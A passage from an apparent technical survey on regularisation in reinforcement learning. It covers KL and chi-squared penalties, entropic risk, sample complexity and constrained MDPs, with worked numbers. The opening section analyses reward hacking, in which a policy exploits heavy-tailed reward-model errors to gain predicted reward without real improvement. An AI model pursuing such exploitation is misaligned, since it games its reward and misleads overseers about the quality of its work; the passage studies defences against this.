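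Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high predicted reward while staying close to the original model and being no more useful. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, so that errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ answers and average 1.5 million. A policy that gives such answers 0.1% of the time, without changing the relative frequencies among them or among the other answers, raises the average predicted reward by about 1,500. Its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.034, because the other 99.9% of its answers are distributed as before. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy at that divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.26.

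The "catastrophe" in the title is that optimisation fails to improve true quality, and the policy in the example need not do serious harm. Kwa and colleagues also show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. Their measurements of existing reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors, so their theorem about heavy-tailed errors is more a warning about future sources of reward than an explanation of present failures. Light tails alone are not fully reassuring, because a reward model that overrates long or flattering answers makes errors that depend on quality.

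Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty. They start from a stated reward, or proxy, that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse than the reference on the true reward. If the correlation is ρ, they show that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ]

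where each gain is over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the reward in question. The χ² divergence is the average, under the reference, of the squared difference between 1 and the ratio of the two occupancy measures. With ρ = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25 and the policy may be worse than the reference.

The χ² divergence increases much more than the KL divergence when a policy makes a very rare action common. For the policy that exploits heavy-tailed errors in the example above, the χ² divergence is about 10¹², while the KL divergence is 0.034. Penalising χ² would therefore effectively rule out that policy.

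Comparing occupancy measures also matters when one choice has lasting effects. Suppose an agent chooses once whether to enter a room with a faulty reward and then stays where it is. The reference policy enters 1% of the time, and the new policy always enters. At γ = 0.99, the KL divergence between the policies, averaged over visits, is 0.046 because they differ at a single step, while the χ² divergence between their occupancy measures is 99. In RLHF with whole answers as actions and a fixed set of prompts, the choice of answer doesn't affect later states, so only the change from KL to χ² matters. Laidlaw and colleagues report that their penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty in four settings, including RLHF. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) also favour χ² for training directly on people's comparisons, and prove that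 it limits the harm from exploiting errors where data are sparse.

Some more recent training omits the KL penalty. With verifiable rewards, there is no learned reward model to exploit, and the language model may have to move far from its original version to improve. Yu and colleagues (2025) drop the KL term in *DAPO* for reasons like these, and Cui and colleagues found that adding one lowered accuracy. Neither result shows how well the penalty protects against a bad reward, because the reward in those experiments was mostly right.

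## Whether an entropy penalty makes a policy averse to risk

An action can turn out badly even when every stated reward and probability is correct. A risk-averse agent gives up some average return to avoid such outcomes. Papers often say that entropy regularisation produces risk-sensitive policies and cite a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson, as Neu and colleagues do. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, credit the 1972 paper with the first study of entropic risk in MDPs. Entropic risk and the soft value are both the logarithm of an average of exponentials, but entropic risk takes that average over all the randomness in the return, whereas the soft value takes it only over the agent's choice of action.

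### Entropic risk and its KL dual

The entropic risk of a random return X is

ρ(X) = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)]

ρ(X) is a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble X. The agent is averse to risk when β is negative and seeks risk when β is positive, though some papers reverse the sign. As β approaches zero, ρ(X) approaches the ordinary average of X.

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. The sure reward is worth 1 at every β. The gamble is worth −log(½ + ½e⁻²) = 0.566 at β = −1 and log(½ + ½e²) = 1.434 at β = 1. Its worth approaches the worst outcome, 0, as β → −∞ and the best outcome, 2, as β → ∞.

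Replacing exp(βX) by 1 + βX + β²X²/2, which is accurate for small β, and then taking the average and the logarithm gives

ρ(X) ≈ E[X] + (β/2) Var[X]

The gamble has a variance of 1, so at β = −0.1 the approximation is 0.95, close to the exact value of 0.9501. At β = −1 the approximation is 0.5 but the exact value is 0.566, because the higher moments of X also matter at that β.

The link with entropy regularisation comes from the KL dual. Let P be the true distribution of outcomes, and let P\* be the distribution that reweights P in proportion to exp(βX). For any distribution P̃ that gives no weight to outcomes P rules out, expanding the logarithms gives

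ρ(X) = E_P̃[X] − (1/β) KL(P̃, P) + (1/β) KL(P̃, P\*)

where KL(P̃, P) is the divergence from P̃ to P. The last term is zero when P̃ = P\*. Otherwise it has the same sign as β, so leaving it out gives a maximum in one case and a minimum in the other:

β > 0: ρ(X) = max over P̃ of { E_P̃[X] − (1/β) KL(P̃, P) }

β < 0: ρ(X) = min over P̃ of { E_P̃[X] + (1/|β|) KL(P̃, P) }

A risk-seeking agent values the gamble as if it could load the coin in its own favour, subject to a penalty for doing so. At β = 1 it would load the coin to give 2 with probability 0.881. The average is then 1.762, and subtracting the penalty of 0.328 leaves 1.434. A risk-averse agent values the gamble as if an opponent could load the coin against it, subject to the same kind of penalty. At β = −1 the average falls to 0.238, and adding the opponent's penalty of 0.328 gives 0.566.

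The second formula also gives a lower bound on the risk-averse agent's average return when the assumed probabilities are wrong. If the true distribution has divergence d from the assumed one, the average return is at least ρ(X) − d/|β|. A coin that gives 2 only 40% of the time has a divergence of 0.020 from a fair one, so at β = −1 the bound is 0.546, compared with an actual average of 0.8.

### The agent's own lottery

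The soft value, τ log Σ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/τ), is the entropic risk of the action value when the agent draws its action from π₀, with β = 1/τ. Since τ is positive, β is also positive, which corresponds to risk-seeking. For the machine without its cost limit, choosing "fast" or "slow" with equal probability earns 0.5 on average, but the soft value at τ = 0.5 is 0.717. This optimism is justified because the agent can change the action probabilities. The maximising distribution is the agent's own softmax policy, which runs the machine fast with probability 0.881.

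The action value accounts for chance in the environment by taking a plain average over next states. An entropy-penalised agent therefore assigns a value of 1 to both a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. With a uniform reference policy, it chooses each half the time at every temperature. The same holds for a sure 1,000 and an even chance of 0 or 2,000.

Suppose the machine can break down. Running it fast now earns 2 on 99% of steps and −98 on the rest, which still averages 1, while running it slow still earns 0. At τ = 0.5 the entropy-penalised operator still runs it fast with probability 0.881. An operator who judged each step by entropic risk would respond to the breakdowns, with β controlling how strongly. At β = −0.1 this operator would value "fast" at −52 and always choose "slow". At β = −0.01 the operator would value "fast" at 0.30 and choose it.

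Most of the caution of the cliff-walking agent, an apparent counterexample, came from the penalty on precise control. Suppose that, on the simplified path at τ = 1, both actions are safe but wind blows the agent off with probability 0.67% at each step, the same as its earlier chance of slipping. The agent no longer has to be precise, so the soft value falls only by the expected loss, about 0.03 per step. To avoid 100 such steps, it would walk three extra steps, the same as an agent with no penalty, compared with 68 when the path required precision.

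### Separate weights on the policy and the transitions

To combine an entropy penalty with a chosen attitude to risk, Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, use two KL terms. One penalises the policy π for departing from π₀. The other penalises an imagined set of transition probabilities P̃ for departing from the true ones, P. They work with costs over a fixed number of steps. In terms of rewards, the agent chooses π to maximise

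E[ total reward − τ Σ log(π/π₀) − (1/β) Σ log(P̃/P) ]

where both sums run over the steps of an episode and the expectation assumes that the agent follows π and that the environment follows P̃. If β is positive, P̃ also maximises this expression, so the agent plans for good luck. If β is negative, P̃ minimises it, so the agent plans for bad luck. The solution satisfies

V(s) = τ log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

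Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ P(s′|s, a) exp(βV(s′))

The first equation is the soft value again. The second replaces the plain average over next states with entropic risk, so τ sets how random the policy is and β sets the attitude to luck. Removing the policy penalty, or holding P̃ at P, recovers the familiar problems. In the choice between the sure 1 and the gamble, with a uniform reference, they lead to different behaviour:

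| Policy penalty | Transitions | Problem | Chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed at P | Ordinary, risk-neutral control | Any, since the two tie |
| None | Free, β = −1 | Risk-averse control | 0% |
| None | Free, β = 1 | Risk-seeking control | 100% |
| τ = 0.5 | Fixed at P | Entropy-regularised control | 50% |
| τ = 0.5 | Free, β = −1 | Both, averse | 30% |
| τ = 0.5 | Free, β = 1 | Both, seeking | 70% |

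If every action has a single possible next state, P̃ cannot differ from P without an infinite penalty, and β makes no difference.

The policy penalty can still help an algorithm find a risk-averse policy. Bhole and colleagues solve the penalised problem repeatedly, using the last policy as the reference each time, as in mirror descent. The penalised objective never exceeds the unpenalised one and equals it at the last policy, so no round can make the policy worse under the unpenalised objective. At τ = 0.5 and β = −1, an agent that starts by gambling 50% of the time gambles 30%, 15% and then 7% of the time over successive rounds. With P̃ fixed at P, the same procedure keeps the agent gambling 50% of the time.

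### Luck treated as choice

The equations become much easier to solve when β = 1/τ. Both steps then use the same exponential, and substituting one into the other gives

exp(V(s)/τ) = Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/τ) Σ P(s′|s, a) exp(V(s′)/τ)

This equation is linear in exp(V/τ), whereas the ordinary Bellman equation contains a maximum. The solution V is τ times the logarithm of the average of exp(total reward/τ) over runs of the reference policy, so a designer can estimate it by simulating that policy many times in parallel. If two tasks differ only in their final reward, mixing their optimal policies with state-dependent weights gives the optimal policy for a third task whose exponentiated final reward is a weighted sum of theirs.

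Bhole and colleagues point out that these properties require equal weights. Since τ is positive, β must be positive too, and the agent seeks risk.

Linearly solvable MDPs, which Todorov introduced in 2006, have the same structure. The agent chooses the transition probabilities directly and incurs a KL penalty for departing from the passive dynamics, which describe how the system would move by itself. If the agent really has this control, the exponential average over next states is a soft value over its own options and reflects no attitude to risk. At τ = 0.5, such an agent could make the fair coin give 2 with probability 0.98, accepting the KL penalty for the change. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, note that agents generally lack this control over transitions. An agent that uses the same equation without it overvalues gambles, because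 it plans as if it could change the odds.

Levine's framework, control as inference, can lead to the same mistake. The naive way to obtain a policy from it is to assume that a run was "optimal" and ask which action the agent probably took:

P(a | optimal) ∝ π₀(a) · E[exp(total reward/τ) | a]

At τ = 0.5, the sure 1 has weight e² = 7.4 and the gamble has weight ½(1 + e⁴) = 27.8, so this policy gambles 79% of the time. It favours the gamble because a good run is evidence that the coin landed well, and the coin matters only if the agent gambled. Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse. At τ = 0.1, the policy would give up the sure 1 more than 99% of the time for a gamble with a 1% chance of 2 and a 99% chance of −98, which averages −97.

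To avoid this, a designer can keep the true transitions fixed and choose the policy whose runs are closest to the "optimal" ones. The result depends on the direction of the KL divergence used to measure closeness. As Bhole and colleagues explain, minimising the divergence from the policy's runs to the optimal runs gives the entropy-regularised policy, which gambles half the time. Minimising it in the other direction gives the naive policy again. A third method, choosing the policy that makes "optimal" runs most probable, is the same as maximising entropic risk at β = 1/τ.

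Ito and Kashima connect the naive policy and the entropy-regularised one by replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family with one adjustable parameter. At temperature 1, changing that parameter changes β. The agent follows the naive policy when β is at its upper limit of 1, is entropy-regularised and risk-neutral when β is 0, and is risk-averse when β is negative.

They also prove that when actions have deterministic outcomes, the entropy-regularised policy is optimal for every value of the parameter, even though the policy is random. In the machine example, with τ = 0.5 and plain entropy, running the machine fast earns 1 − 0.5 log 0.881 = 1.063 and running it slow earns 0 − 0.5 log 0.119 = 1.063. The sum of reward and entropy bonus is the same whichever action the agent draws, so a risk-averse agent has no variation to avoid. This holds only if the bonus counts as part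 of the return, because the reward alone still varies between 1 and 0.

### Maximum entropy as a special case of the exponential criterion

Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, read the relationship differently. They describe maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as a special case of maximising entropic risk. Their argument starts from the dual for positive β, applied to whole runs of the process. If the reference distribution over runs is uniform, the KL penalty equals a constant minus the entropy of the runs, so the dual becomes

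max over distributions of runs of { E[total reward] + (1/β) · entropy of the runs }

which looks like the maximum-entropy objective with τ = 1/β.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion rests on what Noorani and colleagues call "heuristic assumptions". First, the uniform reference replaces the distribution of runs that the agent's policy produces. Entropic risk under a fixed reference no longer depends on the policy, so the agent can optimise only the imagined distribution in the dual. Second, optimising that distribution can change the transitions as well as the actions, and its entropy includes the randomness of the environment, whereas the usual entropy bonus covers only the actions.

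The choice between the sure 1 and the gamble has three possible runs, one for the sure amount and two for the gamble. At β = 2, with a uniform reference, their weights are e², 1 and e⁴, so the imagined agent gambles 88% of the time. If both outcomes of the gamble paid 1, the imagined agent would still gamble two thirds of the time, because two of the three runs contain the gamble. The entropy-regularised agent chooses the gamble half the time in both cases.

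The assumptions are harmless when every action has a certain outcome and every run has the same number of steps, with the same number of actions available at each. The agent then controls the whole run, and a uniform policy makes all runs equally likely. But such an environment has no randomness for the agent to be averse to. The argument also needs β > 0, which Noorani and colleagues label risk-seeking, so even on their reading it doesn't support the claim that an entropy bonus makes an agent cautious.

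### How much worse the worst outcomes can become

An entropy penalty also adds randomness to the choice of action. An operator who always runs the original machine fast earns exactly 1 per step, while one who does so with probability 0.881 sometimes earns 0. Ashlag and colleagues prove that this added randomness can worsen the worst outcomes without limit.

They measure risk by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes. (The formula in their paper is the version for costs and would average the best outcomes if applied to returns, but their proof uses the worst ones, as the theorem requires.) For any temperature, any fraction and any number M, they construct an MDP in which the entropy-regularised optimum has a CVaR at least M lower than that of the unregularised optimum. The theorem covers both policy and state entropy.

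In the construction, the agent chooses once between a sure return and a gamble whose average return is very slightly lower. An agent with no penalty always takes the sure return. An agent with a policy-entropy penalty gambles almost half the time if the difference between the averages is tiny compared with the temperature. The gamble's bad outcome can be arbitrarily bad, as long as its good outcome is high enough to keep the average the same.

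For instance, suppose the sure return is 1, and the gamble gives −1,000 with probability 0.1 and 112.21 otherwise, for an average of 0.99. At τ = 0.5 the penalised agent gambles 49.5% of the time and loses 1,000 in 4.95% of runs. Its CVaR over the worst 5% of runs is about −990, compared with 1 for the unpenalised agent. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 would nearly stop the agent from taking this gamble, but it would still often take one averaging 0.99999.

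The unpenalised agent is safe here only because the sure return has the higher average. If the good outcome rises to 112.23, the gamble averages 1.01, so the unpenalised agent always takes it, and its CVaR over the worst 20% of runs is −444. The penalised agent now gambles 50.5% of the time, which improves the CVaR to −252. In both versions, the penalty pulls the agent towards an even split regardless of the size of the possible loss. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that entropy usually makes bad outcomes worse.

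### Algorithms that are averse to risk

An agent becomes averse to risk when it replaces the plain average over next states with entropic risk at a negative β. Ito and Kashima made this change to soft actor-critic and tested it on a simulated pendulum. They trained policies on a pendulum of length 1, then ran them without retraining at lengths of 1.25 and 1.5. The more risk-averse policies lost less performance. At length 1.5, the distribution of costs for ordinary soft actor-critic developed a second peak at high values, while the distribution for the most risk-averse policy shown changed little. The evidence is limited because they chose one trained policy per setting and tested only one task.

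The method also worked only for very small values of β. Learning failed when |β| exceeded 0.03 because the updates contain exponentials of the action values, which become too large or too small for the computer to represent. The same problem arises whenever a learner estimates exp(β × return) directly. With β = 1, a return of 100 becomes about 3 × 10⁴³, which is beyond the range of the standard 32-bit numbers that neural networks often use.

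Granados and Pacheco show this even with a table of values. Their agent had to cross a 10 × 10 grid past a cliff, and each move had a 0.2 probability of taking it to a random neighbouring square. With a negative β the agent took a long route away from the cliff, and with a positive β it walked along the edge. Unlike the entropy-penalised cliff walker, this agent was responding to slips it could not control. But at β = −10 the estimates grew so large that it never learned to reach its destination.

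Their algorithm, risk-sensitive exponential actor-critic, reduces the problem by having the critic network output the logarithm of the exponential value. It also rescales the critic's gradients and limits their size. They tested it on balancing a pole on a cart, with β set to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. The new critic led to optimal policies at all four settings, whereas a critic that learned the exponential directly did so at only one.

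They then tested risk aversion with a choice much like the one between the sure 1 and the gamble. In three simulated robot tasks, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, the robot could earn reward by moving left or right, but on one side the reward included random noise. The noise averaged zero, so a risk-neutral agent would have no reason to avoid it. Over ten runs per task, the new algorithm learned to stay mostly out of the noisy regions and earned returns comparable to those of other risk-averse methods. It did better in every task than an earlier actor-critic by Noorani and colleagues that also uses entropic risk. In an inverted-pendulum task, changing β from −1 to 1 made the agent seek the noisy region.

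The algorithm uses a deterministic policy, adds noise only for exploration, and has no entropy bonus, so its caution does not come from entropy. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their safeguards may not prevent instability in every setting and that the designer must tune β for each task.

### The price in data

A risk-sensitive agent may also need far more experience, even with better numerical methods. Suppose a policy normally returns 10 but returns 0 with probability e⁻¹⁰, about once in 22,000 runs. The rare failure lowers the average return by less than 0.0005. At β = −1, however, it doubles the average of exp(−return) and so lowers the certainty equivalent by log 2, or 0.69. An agent that has seen only 1,000 runs has probably never encountered this failure.

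Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, measure this cost for a learner with a simulator that can sample the next state from any state-action pair. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent applies entropic risk afresh at every step, which is not the same as applying it once to the whole discounted return. With S states and A actions, estimating every optimal action value to within ε takes at most about

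SA · exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) / (ε² (1 − γ)² β²)

samples, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. An earlier result by Mortensen and Talebi shows that no algorithm can manage with fewer than about SA · exp(|β|/(1 − γ))/(ε²β²) in the worst case, so the exponential factor is unavoidable. The previous upper bound had the square of that factor. For comparison, a risk-neutral learner needs about SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) samples, which involves no exponential.

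With β = −1, the exponential factor is about 22,000 at γ = 0.9 and 3 × 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. The factor is the same for risk-seeking agents, which must find rare successes instead of rare failures.

The exponential factor is much smaller when the aversion is mild. At γ = 0.9, where returns run from 0 to 10, setting β = −0.1 reduces it to 2.7. The agent still values an even chance of next states worth 0 or 10 at only 3.8, well below the average of 5. The factor becomes prohibitively large when |β| is large compared with 1 − γ, as it is for an agent that looks far ahead and gives great weight to very rare losses.

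A real learner often has no simulator that can start from any state and must play whole episodes from the beginning. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, prove that for small ε such a learner needs at least on the order of

SAH · exp(|β|G)/ε²

episodes in the worst case, where H is the length of an episode and G is the largest total reward that any episode can produce. In their hard example, the agent has to take one particular action in one particular state at one particular time, which slightly improves its chance of reaching a rewarding state. For a risk-averse agent, they make failure so rare that the learner needs an enormous number of episodes to notice the improvement. They also report an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors when ε is small.

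The exponent contains G rather than the episode length, so the bound need not be large for a long task with sparse rewards. With 100 steps, rewards of at most 1 per step and β = −1, a bound based on length would contain a factor of e¹⁰⁰. If no episode can earn more than 5 in total, the bound based on G contains a factor of only e⁵, about 148.

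## Enforcing constraints with Lagrange multipliers and an entropy term

With plain entropy, the machine's operator exceeds the cost limit of 0.4 at every temperature. Aversion to risk would not help either, because the cost of running the machine fast is certain. On the fourth view, therefore, a separate mechanism enforces the limit, and entropy makes that mechanism stable. The mechanism is often a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty per unit of cost that rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

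### A price on running the machine fast

At price λ the operator maximises

p − λ(p − 0.4)

so running the machine fast is worth 1 − λ more than running it slow. Below a price of 1 the best choice is p = 1, and above it the best choice is p = 0. At exactly 1 every p scores 0.4, so the right price gives the operator no reason to choose the right policy.

A simple algorithm alternates between policy and price. The operator picks the best p for the current price, and the price then changes by η(p − 0.4), where η is a step size. With η = 0.5 and a starting price of 0.95, the first six rounds are:

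| Round | Price, no entropy | p, no entropy | Price, τ = 0.5 | p, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.012 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.059 | 0.470 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.095 | 0.453 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0 | 1.121 | 0.440 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.141 | 0.430 |

Without entropy, round 6 repeats round 1, so the cycle never ends. The average of p over the cycle is exactly 0.4, but the operator never uses that value. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1, but the operator still switches p between 0 and 1.

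With plain entropy, the best policy at price λ is the softmax policy for a reward gap of 1 − λ. It gives p = 0.4 when (1 − λ)/τ = log(0.4/0.6) = −0.405, so the correct price is

λ = 1 + 0.405τ

At τ = 0.5 this is 1.203, which is above 1 because the multiplier has to offset the entropy bonus as well as the reward.

With an entropy term, the right fixed multiplier makes p = 0.4 the only optimum, but errors in the multiplier shift p, especially at low temperatures. A multiplier that is 0.05 too low raises p from 0.4 to 0.42 at τ = 0.5, and to 0.52 at τ = 0.1.

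### A smooth dual function

Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, prove that entropy has a similar effect in CMDPs with many states and several limits. Their dual function D(λ) is the highest score any policy can reach when the multipliers are λ. D is always convex, and the correct multipliers are those that minimise it.

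For the machine without entropy, D(λ) = 0.4λ + max(0, 1 − λ), which is two straight lines meeting at λ = 1. The slope, 0.4 − p, jumps there from −0.6 to 0.4. With entropy, the function becomes

D(λ) = 0.4λ + τ log[1 + exp((1 − λ)/τ)]

and its slope changes by at most 1/(4τ) per unit of price. Functions whose slope changes at a limited rate are called smooth. Entropy makes the dual smooth because changing the price changes the agent's effective reward, and a strongly convex penalty limits how far the best policy moves in response.

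An algorithm can use Nesterov's acceleration on a smooth function, taking each step from a point extrapolated beyond the latest one. The method of Ying and colleagues uses natural policy gradient in an inner loop to find a nearly optimal policy for the current Lagrange multiplier, and an outer loop updates the multiplier with acceleration. After T multiplier updates, the error in the dual function is of order 1/T².

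Without entropy, a small dual error does not guarantee a good policy. A multiplier of 0.9999 for the machine has a dual error of only 0.00006, yet the operator always runs it fast. With entropy, a dual error of ε means the return and the violation are both within order √ε of their correct values. At τ = 0.5, for example, a dual error of 0.0001 means p is off by about 0.01. The errors in the return and the violation therefore shrink like 1/T, or slightly more slowly if the inner loop's updates are counted, since each inner loop needs on the order of log T updates.

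The theorem covers finite problems in which the learner can calculate values exactly. It also assumes that:

- some policy meets every limit with room to spare;
- the lowest value of the dual function equals the best penalised return within the limits (strong duality);
- every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency.

The first assumption, Slater's condition, keeps the correct multiplier finite. For the machine, "always slow" is 0.4 below the limit, so the paper's bound implies a multiplier of at most 1 + 1.68τ. If the operator must never run the machine fast, the limit is 0 and no policy is strictly below it. Any multiplier above 1 would enforce this ban without entropy, but with entropy the softmax policy runs the machine fast with positive probability at every finite multiplier, so the multiplier rises forever. Even a limit of 0.001 needs a multiplier of 1 + 6.9τ.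 Entropy is therefore better suited to limiting how often something happens than to prohibiting it.

The bound on how fast the slope can change also grows in proportion to 1/τ, and its constant is very loose. For the machine at γ = 0.9, with values not scaled by 1 − γ, the formula bounds the change in slope at about 2,800/τ per unit change in the multiplier, whereas the true maximum is 2.5/τ. The theory sets the step size from this constant, so the multiplier moves far more slowly than it needs to.

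The 1/T rate applies only to the penalised problem. To solve the original CMDP, Ying and colleagues lower the temperature in proportion to the error they will accept, which slows convergence to about 1/√T. Earlier methods without entropy already had that rate, so in this analysis entropy does not speed up convergence to the original optimum. The machine is an exception, because its penalised optimum is p = 0.4 at every temperature.

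When there is only one limit, the learner can find the multiplier much faster by bisection. It tries the middle of the range of possible values and checks whether the resulting policy exceeds the limit. If it does, the correct multiplier is in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. Ten checks narrow a range of width 2 to about 0.002. Ying and colleagues prove that this method needs only about log²(1/ε) updates to come within ε, even for the original problem.

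### Average and last iterates

Finding a nearly optimal policy for every value of the multiplier λ takes a lot of computation, so many algorithms make one small update to the policy and one to λ at the same time. In the machine example without the entropy term, each update adds η(1 − λ) to the log-odds of "fast" and η(p − 0.4) to λ.

These updates overshoot because the multiplier keeps rising while p is above 0.4. By the time p has fallen to 0.4, the multiplier is above 1 and pushes p lower still. With η = 0.1, the policy and the multiplier circle the solution about once every 128 updates, and near the solution each update widens the circle by about 0.12%.

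Classical guarantees avoid this problem because they apply to an average over all the policies so far, or to a mixture policy, which picks one of them at random. The last iterate, the policy the algorithm has when it stops, may be anywhere on the circle. In the six-round example, a mixture over one full cycle meets the limit in expectation, but two times in five it picks the policy that always runs the machine fast.

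*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives a convergence guarantee for the last iterate. The method adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic penalty, ½τλ², on the multiplier. In the machine example, each update first multiplies the log-odds and λ by 1 − ητ, then makes the usual change. With η = τ = 0.1, the circle now shrinks by about 0.9% per update. With either addition alone, it would shrink by about 0.4%, so entropy provides only part of the stability.

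After about 1/ε⁶ updates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, every later policy is within ε of the best return and exceeds the limit by at most ε. For ε = 0.1 that is a million updates, whereas guarantees for averages need on the order of 1/ε², or a hundred. The theorem does not cover the policies before that point.

The quadratic penalty also pushes the solution over the limit. It holds the multiplier λ down, and λ settles only when the excess cost equals τλ. At τ = 0.1, the machine settles at λ = 1 and p = 0.5, well over the limit. At τ = 0.01, it settles at p = 0.410. Ding and colleagues propose training with a slightly stricter limit. At τ = 0.01, a training limit of 0.389 brings p to 0.399. They prove that, for small enough ε, tightening the limit by a suitable margin makes the last policy meet the true limit exactly while reducing its return by at most ε.

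Their second method has no entropy term. To account for overshoot, it makes a trial update, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient for the real update. Its error falls exponentially, so it needs only about log²(1/ε) updates. The proof requires every state to have a positive starting probability and all optimal policies to visit any given state equally often. The rate also depends on a constant that may be very small in some problems.

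In a small experiment comparing four methods with a step size of 0.1, the method without entropy hardly oscillated and reached the highest return. The entropy-regularised method, at τ = 0.08, oscillated at first and then settled at a slightly lower return. Both met the constraint at the end. Natural policy gradient with an ordinary multiplier kept oscillating, and its last policy broke the constraint. The fourth method, which adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller, was stable but had a much lower return. Entropy can therefore stop a multiplier from oscillating, but on this evidence it is not the best way to do so.

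### Violations that cancel out

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of adding up constraint violations over a series of episodes. Weak regret adds every difference between cost and limit, including the negative ones, so a very cautious episode can make up for a dangerous one. Strong regret adds only the differences from episodes that exceed the limit. The paper applies the same distinction to lost return.

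In the cycle without entropy, the five differences between cost and limit are 0.6, −0.4, −0.4, 0.6 and −0.4. They add up to zero, as do the differences in return, so the algorithm has no error by the weak measure. The strong measure counts only the positive cost differences, so violations total 1.2 per cycle, or 240 after 1,000 rounds. Müller and colleagues point out that driving too cautiously in one episode does not undo a crash in the previous one.

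With entropy at τ = 0.5, the total excess cost in the example is at most 0.51, because each round raises the multiplier by half the excess and the multiplier only has to rise from 0.95 to 1.203. Every round still breaks the limit, but by a shrinking amount. If the multiplier starts at 2 instead, p starts at 0.12 and rises towards 0.4 without crossing it. This higher start loses about 1.6 in total reward. Without entropy, a high starting multiplier only postpones the first violation, because p jumps to 1 as soon as the multiplier falls below 1.

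An agent in an unfamiliar environment must also estimate costs. Müller and colleagues combine Ding and colleagues' updates with optimistic estimates of poorly known actions. They prove that both strong regrets grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode tends to zero. This was the first such proof for an efficient algorithm that updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together. Methods that solve a linear programme in each episode already had guarantees without cancellation, but they are harder to scale up.

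The result requires finite numbers of states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and for there to be a policy that stays strictly within the limits, but it requires no prior knowledge of the environment. It also covers multiple limits. Ding and colleagues wrote that their analysis extends readily from one limit to several, but Müller and colleagues found this step difficult and supplied a proof. In tests on simple environments, strong regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes for Müller and colleagues' algorithm, but not for unregularised ones.

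Violations can still occur when their total grows slowly, and most of them may come early. If the total were √K after K episodes, for example, it would be 10 after 100 episodes and 100 after 10,000, while the average per episode would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. A bound on this total is stronger than a guarantee about the final policy, but weaker than a limit on risk in every episode, which Mazumdar and colleagues aim for with safety margins and known safe actions.

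### Uncertain transitions

A multiplier tuned to the wrong transition probabilities enforces the wrong limit on expected cost. Suppose the limit is 0.4, each machine breakdown has a cost of 1, and a fast step causes a breakdown with a probability between 0.8 and 1. A designer who assumes 0.8 would allow the fast step with probability p = 0.5, and the true expected cost could then be 0.5. Planning for the worst case gives p = 0.4, with an expected cost between 0.32 and 0.4.

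Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, build this kind of planning into an algorithm that alternates between improving the policy, searching a set of plausible transition probabilities for the most damaging ones, and adjusting the multipliers. They prove that, with exact values, the error falls like 1/T without entropy and exponentially with it. When the learner has to estimate values from samples, the rate is about 1/T^(1/3).

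The exponential rate is a weaker guarantee than it appears, because it applies only to the entropy-regularised objective and the error also includes any inaccuracy in the search for the worst transitions. The proof also relies on a result for fixed multipliers. It shows how fast the policy adapts to a given multiplier, whereas the oscillations arise when the multipliers and the policy change together. The theory also requires a policy that stays within the limits, with room to spare, under every plausible set of transition probabilities. For the machine, "always slow" meets this condition, but a robot that might slip whatever it does may have no such policy.

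The sampled version of the algorithm penalises departures from the previous policy instead of rewarding entropy, so, like mirror descent, it can approach the unpenalised optimum. Bossens and Nitanda build on an earlier method for known transitions. They report that the earlier method reaches an error of order log T/T on the original problem, better than the 1/√T that Ying and colleagues obtain with a fixed uniform reference. However, the log T/T guarantee is for an average over past policies.

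### Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic

Soft actor-critic already has an entropy bonus, so adding a Lagrange multiplier on cost gives an algorithm with both an entropy term and a constraint. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) makes two main changes to the usual version. It trains several reward critics with random noise in the updates (the "Langevin" part), which is meant to make the value estimates more reliable. It also bases the multiplier on CVaR, here the average cost of the worst half of recent episodes, instead of the average over all of them.

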